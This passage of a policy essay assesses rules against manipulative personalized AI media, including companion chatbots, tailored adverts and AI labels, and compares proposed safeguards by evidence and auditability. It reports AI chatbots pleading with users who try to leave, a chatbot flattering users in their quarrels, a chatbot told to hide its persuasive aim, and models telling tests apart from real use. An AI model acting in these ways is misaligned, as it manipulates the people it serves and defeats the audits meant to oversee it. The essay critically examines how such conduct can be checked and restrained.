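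When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would ban every manipulative farewell in the audit, even hinting at something left unsaid. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. Providers also need the user's explicit consent, or another legal basis, before sharing conversations with third parties, which would restrict the kind of tracking found on Western chatbot sites.

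The Chinese measures apply even without significant harm, but they exclude customer service and anything else without continuing emotional interaction, so a single personalized song or advert would fall outside them. The fines are small, at most RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), though authorities can order a provider to stop the service. The article that bans emotional manipulation also prohibits content that violates "socialist core values", so the measures protect users but also give the state control over what companions talk about. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) noted in April that regulators were also consulting on separate rules for digital virtual humans.

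### Enforcement so far

The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation have barely been tested. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reported that no authority had formally enforced any Article 5 ban by April, and explained that national authorities would not have their full powers until August. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), the best-known recent investigations of generative AI concern sexualized images, such as those made with Grok.

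Italy has already used data protection law against a companion app. In 2023 its data protection authority blocked Replika, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka, the company behind the app, €5 million. The fine, however, was for data protection failures, such as processing data without a proper legal basis and not checking users' ages.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. In 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no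 court ruled on whether the chatbot had manipulated him.

### Small losses spread over many people

Personalized media is most likely to escape the law when it does a little harm to many people. Suppose tailored adverts persuade 5 extra people in every 100,000 to spend €30 on something they don't want. An advertiser who reached 40 million people would take €60,000 from 2,000 customers. Nobody would lose more than €30, so the AI Act's ban would probably not apply, even though the Commission considers the number of people affected when it assesses harm.

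Consumer law deals better with small harms spread across many people. The EU directive has no harm threshold, and under the FTC's 1980 statement a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. But an authority would still have to detect an effect of 5 in 100,000, and measuring one that small in the 2017 beauty campaign took more than three million viewers. In practice, only the advertiser or the platform could run that test.

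Lost time is even harder to prove, because there is no receipt for it. The most effective reply to a user's goodbye kept people for an extra 82 seconds. If an app used it a million times a day, its users would spend about 23,000 extra hours in conversations they had tried to end, but no single user would have much to complain about.

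## Disclosure, consent and design limits: which can be defended

The law struggles with harms too small for any one person to complain about, but safeguards that apply in advance don't depend on complaints. The main proposals would make companies disclose more, limit the data they can use, or limit what they can build. A safeguard worth defending should pass four tests:

1. It addresses something that makes influence wrong, such as concealment, the use of a private weakness, a feeling irrelevant to the choice, or pressure on someone who has already decided.
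2. Evidence suggests that it works.
3. People outside the company can check whether the company complies.
4. It leaves art, therapy and wanted personalization alone.

Some simple proposals fail the last test. For example, a ban on AI media that makes people cry would have stopped Winnie Anderson-Brown from hearing her father's song.

### Labels for AI-made work

Labeling media as AI-generated guards against deception about its source. That matters a great deal to a parent who gets an AI-generated call in their daughter's voice, but much less to someone reading a sound argument about public policy.

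In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (range −1.73 to 1.96), although about 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. However, these messages relied on evidence, and the researchers expect labels to reduce persuasion more when AI messages sound more human.

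Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee ran two experiments with AI-generated emotional video adverts. The study appeared in the *Journal of Interactive Advertising* in July 2026, and Nordqvist (2026) describes it in *Why some AI ads feel creepy while others work*. Telling viewers that an advert was made with AI could make it seem eerier, which reduced the emotion they felt and made them like it less. In the second experiment, viewers were more forgiving when the use of AI suited the advert's theme. When it didn't, they were more likely to suspect the advertiser of cutting costs.

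The label may therefore be weakest against personalized adverts. In the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026), Choi's example of a good match is a campaign that gives each consumer an experience that would otherwise be impossible. A film set in the viewer's childhood street would fit. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), also describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship did little to weaken messages matched to the reader's personality.

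Choi and Magee did not measure sales, and the evidence on how disclosure affects behaviour is conflicting. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that disclosing AI cut clicks on image adverts by 31.5%, but the paper's abstract, on the website of the consultancy Compass Lexecon (2025), gives that figure as the maximum. The research company MediaScience tested four labels on video adverts with 900 Americans. According to TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, none significantly changed brand choice or how much people liked the advert. MediaScience has also developed an AI video platform, so it has an interest in that result. Viewers preferred an icon to a text label, but the icon made them least aware of the AI.

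A deepfake may still influence viewers who believe the label identifying it as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a faked video in which a fictional official admits taking a bribe. Viewers rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). In the second of three experiments, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with a warning that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group whose video hid the confession under background noise. The warning thus removed nearly two-thirds of the video's effect.

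The remaining third or so is worrying because people relied on the video even when they believed the warning. But these groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and some participants may have treated the video as part of the fictional story they had to judge. A more general warning that deepfakes exist lowered belief in a genuine version of the confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Labels should therefore identify particular items, because general warnings also reduce trust in real recordings.

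### The influence or only the liking

Labels can make people think less of an AI without making them less open to its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a version of GPT-4o to discuss a real quarrel. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some people saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version of the warning also mentioned harm to relationships.

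The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how sure people were that they had been right, or how willing they were to apologize and make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the uncertainty ranges for how sure people were extended to reductions of about 0.2 standard deviations. People who saw the warnings felt as understood and cared for as those who didn't, which may be why the flattery still worked.

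*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An AI label changed how people evaluated faces, but did not change a brain signal associated with emotional processing. The researchers see this as a point in favour of labels, because a label gives people information to weigh without manipulating their feelings. However, the result gives less reason to hope that labels will protect people from emotional media. Choi and Magee did find that viewers felt less, but they studied responses to whole adverts and relied on viewers' own reports.

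### Telling people about the tailoring and the purpose

A notice that a message was tailored addresses concealment more directly than an AI label does. It would tell the viewer of the charity film that the street was chosen deliberately. The best-known test added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political adverts, and Carrella and colleagues judged the warnings' effect too weak to matter. They compared the effect with the whole rating scale. The estimates look less negligible when compared with the advantage of matching, which the warnings were meant to remove. The warnings reduced that advantage by about 12%, 22% and 37% in the three studies, though only the last reduction was statistically significant.

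The wording may have been part of the problem. The pop-up told people that the advert's style seemed tailored to appeal to them, and the researchers suspect that some took this as confirmation that the advert suited them. A notice that named the data, such as "We chose this street because you grew up there", might have a different effect, but those studies didn't test one.

Noticing the tailoring is not enough to protect people either. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. In half the conversations, the AI kept the same recommendation and evidence but framed its arguments around the person's demographics and values. With this framing, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The odds of moving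 further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (range 1.23 to 3.38 times). Adapting the AI's manner to the person's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

People recognized the personalization and said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. This is among the better evidence for a gain from personalization, because the comparison was the same AI making the same case without tailoring. However, the choice was unusual in that all three options were equally defensible, so a small push can change their order.

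Disclosing the purpose has worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 |
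|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed because at least 98% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, already knew they were talking to an AI. They did not know the purpose, and disclosing it cut the effect by about half.

The instructions on the card included an order to conceal the persuasive goal, and the experiment can't show how much that line contributed to the card's effect. Most people would be on their guard after reading that a chatbot had been told to hide its aim. A campaign that dropped the order would show a milder notice and might keep more of its influence, which seems a fair reward for being open.

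These results are easier to reconcile with those of Ibrahim and colleagues if people discount what a chatbot says more readily when it is used to get something from them, as the campaign's was, than when it tells them what they hope to hear. Companion apps are often closer to the flattering chatbot, so a notice of purpose may protect their users less.

### Consent and limits on data

Disclosure still leaves the company holding a person's private information. An opt-in rule would require the company to get separate permission before using someone's moods, bodily signals or intimate messages to tailor media. The rule would address the use of private weaknesses, including grief and loneliness, which most laws leave out. No experiment has tested whether asking first reduces manipulation, so the case for the rule rests mainly on fairness to the person.

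Consent can also mean little. Carrella and colleagues cite research showing that people find personalized services more acceptable than the data collection those services need. Someone who wants a song for a dying parent will probably agree to whatever terms come with it. Permission should therefore cover only one purpose. If a family describes a sick child's hobbies on a form to get a song, using those details to advertise toys would require separate consent.

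A ban on using private conversations to sell things applies the same principle to chatbots. People who tell a chatbot about their divorce to get help would reasonably expect the company to use the information only for that. Outsiders can't see what a company does with chats internally, but they could test this indirectly by having volunteers mention an obscure hobby to a chatbot and nowhere else, then counting the adverts they see for it. A comparison group that never mentioned the hobby would show how often such adverts appear anyway.

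Advertisers could instead match adverts to the page a person is reading. KU News' *Effective advertising without spying* describes four experiments by Vaibhav Diwanji at the University of Kansas, published in 2026, with more than 1,000 people in all. AI matched adverts to a website's content without using personal data. People paid more attention to adverts that seemed to fit the page and thought them more valuable. Animated adverts did better than static ones, and adverts within articles did better than those at the side.

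Diwanji argues that adverts can be relevant without surveillance. The experiments support the more modest claim that a good match with the page helps. The university's account mentions no comparison with adverts targeted at the person, so it is unclear how much money an advertiser would lose by switching to adverts matched to the page.

Matching adverts to context also means something different in a chatbot, where the context is whatever the user has just confided rather than a public newspaper article. An assistant that shows a funeral plan to someone writing about a bereavement is matching the advert to the context, but also using intimate data. The rule works only if "context" means published material.

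### Limits on design

The farewell audit gives a good reason to stop companies from training chatbots to prolong conversations. A chatbot that pleads with someone who has said goodbye is pressuring them to reverse a decision, and Flourish works without doing this. Auditors can repeat the test without access to a company's internal systems by saying goodbye to its chatbot a few hundred times. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that, to reduce flattery, models offer several perspectives or ask questions before agreeing with the user.

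A ban on optimizing for distress needs more care, because sad songs and therapy both involve painful feelings. The ban can depend on the company's purpose. A music service could make a listener cry if the listener wants that, but it could not keep listeners sad after learning that sad people buy more. Regulators would need access to internal records, because only those would show what a company had trained its system to increase.

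Nobody should be able to use a relative's face or voice to persuade someone without the relative's permission. The Gemini app already requires permission for its avatars. No study has tested persuasion by a simulated relative, so the evidence is indirect. But if a third of a fake confession's effect can remain after a clear warning, a label on the insurance advert probably isn't enough.

A will could settle whether AI may imitate a person after their death. Without one, the family could decide on private uses such as a memorial. Commercial use should require permission the person gave while alive, because a company could otherwise persuade one heir to sell the voice and then use it to influence the others.

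Stricter defaults for minors would be a precaution, since the farewell experiments included only adults. A sensible default would rule out adverts based on chats, attempts to delay a goodbye and romantic AI partners. Auditors could check it with accounts registered as belonging to 14-year-olds. Verifying real users' ages is harder, because it usually means collecting more data about everyone. Parents could still order a song like the one Tobias heard, because the default would restrict what companies initiate.

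A switch that turns personalization off is easy to check, and people who like tailoring can keep it. The switch would not remove the assistant's influence, however. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) concludes that even without personalization, an AI assistant is more likely than an expert to persuade people. In that experiment, framing advice around the user's interests and giving the assistant a warm manner each reduced persuasion when used alone but increased it when combined. The switch is more useful for comparison, because someone who asks for investment advice with and without their profile can see what the profile changed.

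### Company rules and audits

Some published company rules, such as Meta's list of excluded topics and OpenAI's minimum size for advertisers' lists, limit what can be used to manipulate people. On broader risks, Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, and that most risk management is still voluntary.

A model's behaviour is better evidence than its maker's promises. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model, was instructed to persuade people without revealing that goal, and it moved them by about 13 points. Whatever rules applied to the model did not prevent this. The experiment had a legitimate purpose, but a campaign could give the same instruction. A useful rule would require a model to tell users whom it is working for when they ask, whatever its instructions. Anyone with access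 to the model could test whether it complies in an afternoon.

Personalized media is harder to audit than a television advert because each person may see something different. Eder and colleagues call for systematic assessment of how models in wide use adapt to their users. An auditor could create pairs of accounts that differ in one respect, such as a recent bereavement, and send the same requests from both. Each request would need many repeats because generated replies vary from one attempt to the next.

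Suppose a companion app pleads with the user to stay after 30% of 200 goodbyes from an ordinary account and 40% of 200 from a bereaved user's account. If the app treated both alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. An auditor who compared twenty such pairs would have about an even chance of finding at least one such gap by luck, and should repeat any positive result with new accounts.

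Invented accounts also lack years of messages and photographs, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volunteers could fill the gap by donating copies of what they were shown. Regulators could also require large companies to show a random group the untailored version and report the difference in purchases, time spent and complaints. These figures matter more than satisfaction scores, because people in the stock experiment changed their decisions without rating the AI any differently.

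### Which proposals pass

| Proposal | Addresses a wrong | Evidence that it works | Outsiders can check | Spares wanted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for AI-made work | Only deception about origin | Mixed | Mostly | Mostly, though it can dull honest emotional work |
| Notice of tailoring and data | Yes | Weak | Only with company records | Yes |
| Notice of purpose and instructions | Yes | Good, from one experiment | Only with company records | Mostly |
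| Opt-in for intimate data | Yes | Untested | Partly | Yes |
| No selling from private chats | Yes | Untested | Partly | Yes |
| Adverts matched to published pages | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| No training to delay goodbyes | Yes | Good for the tactics, untested for the ban | Yes, for the replies | Yes |
| No optimizing for distress | Yes | Untested | Only with company records | Yes, if it follows purpose |
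| Permission for likenesses | Yes | Indirect | Partly | Yes, with room for private memorials |
| Stricter defaults for minors | Yes | Untested | Mostly | Yes |
| Unpersonalized version | Partly | Weak | Yes | Yes |

The ban on delaying goodbyes is the most defensible rule overall. Notice of purpose has the best experimental support, but it depends on the sender telling the truth, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. The data limits are defensible in principle but still need evidence. An AI label alone is the weakest disclosure rule against persuasion, but it is still worth having against impersonation.

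### Objections

Critics can call these rules paternalistic, since adults may want a sad song, a clingy companion or a conversation with a simulated father. Most of the proposals leave adults that choice, because the proposals restrict what a company does without being asked. The goodbye rule is the difficult case because some lonely people may like a chatbot that asks them to stay. They could turn that on themselves, provided that the company did not make it the default or reward the chatbot for the extra minutes.

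Any rule limiting how moving a message may be faces a serious objection on free expression grounds. Charities, novelists and political campaigns all need emotion, and an official who could ban "excessive" feeling could ban a great deal of protest. The defensible proposals avoid this by regulating data, identity, training goals and undisclosed sponsors, so an insurer could still run a moving advertisement with an actor and a good script.

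Some useful tailoring would be lost. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might use persuasive chatbots to inform people, and the notice of purpose in their study also made people judge the campaign more harshly. A vaccination service that had to show such a notice might persuade fewer people. Still, a public body has more to lose than most if people later discover that it hid its aims. Tailoring that people ask for, such as a reminder in their own language, would only need a clear request for the data.

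Evasion is the hardest objection to answer. In *AI in disguise*, which covers more than 16 billion advert views, adverts with AI-generated images got more clicks than those with human-made ones, but only when the images did not look like AI. Advertisers therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and fraudsters will ignore every rule. The answer is to put the duties on the companies that run the large assistants, advertising systems and voice generators, which are few enough to inspect and have revenue to lose. People using freely downloadable software would escape these duties, but they would still need a platform to reach an audience or, in a voice-cloning scam, a victim who doesn't call the person whose voice was cloned.
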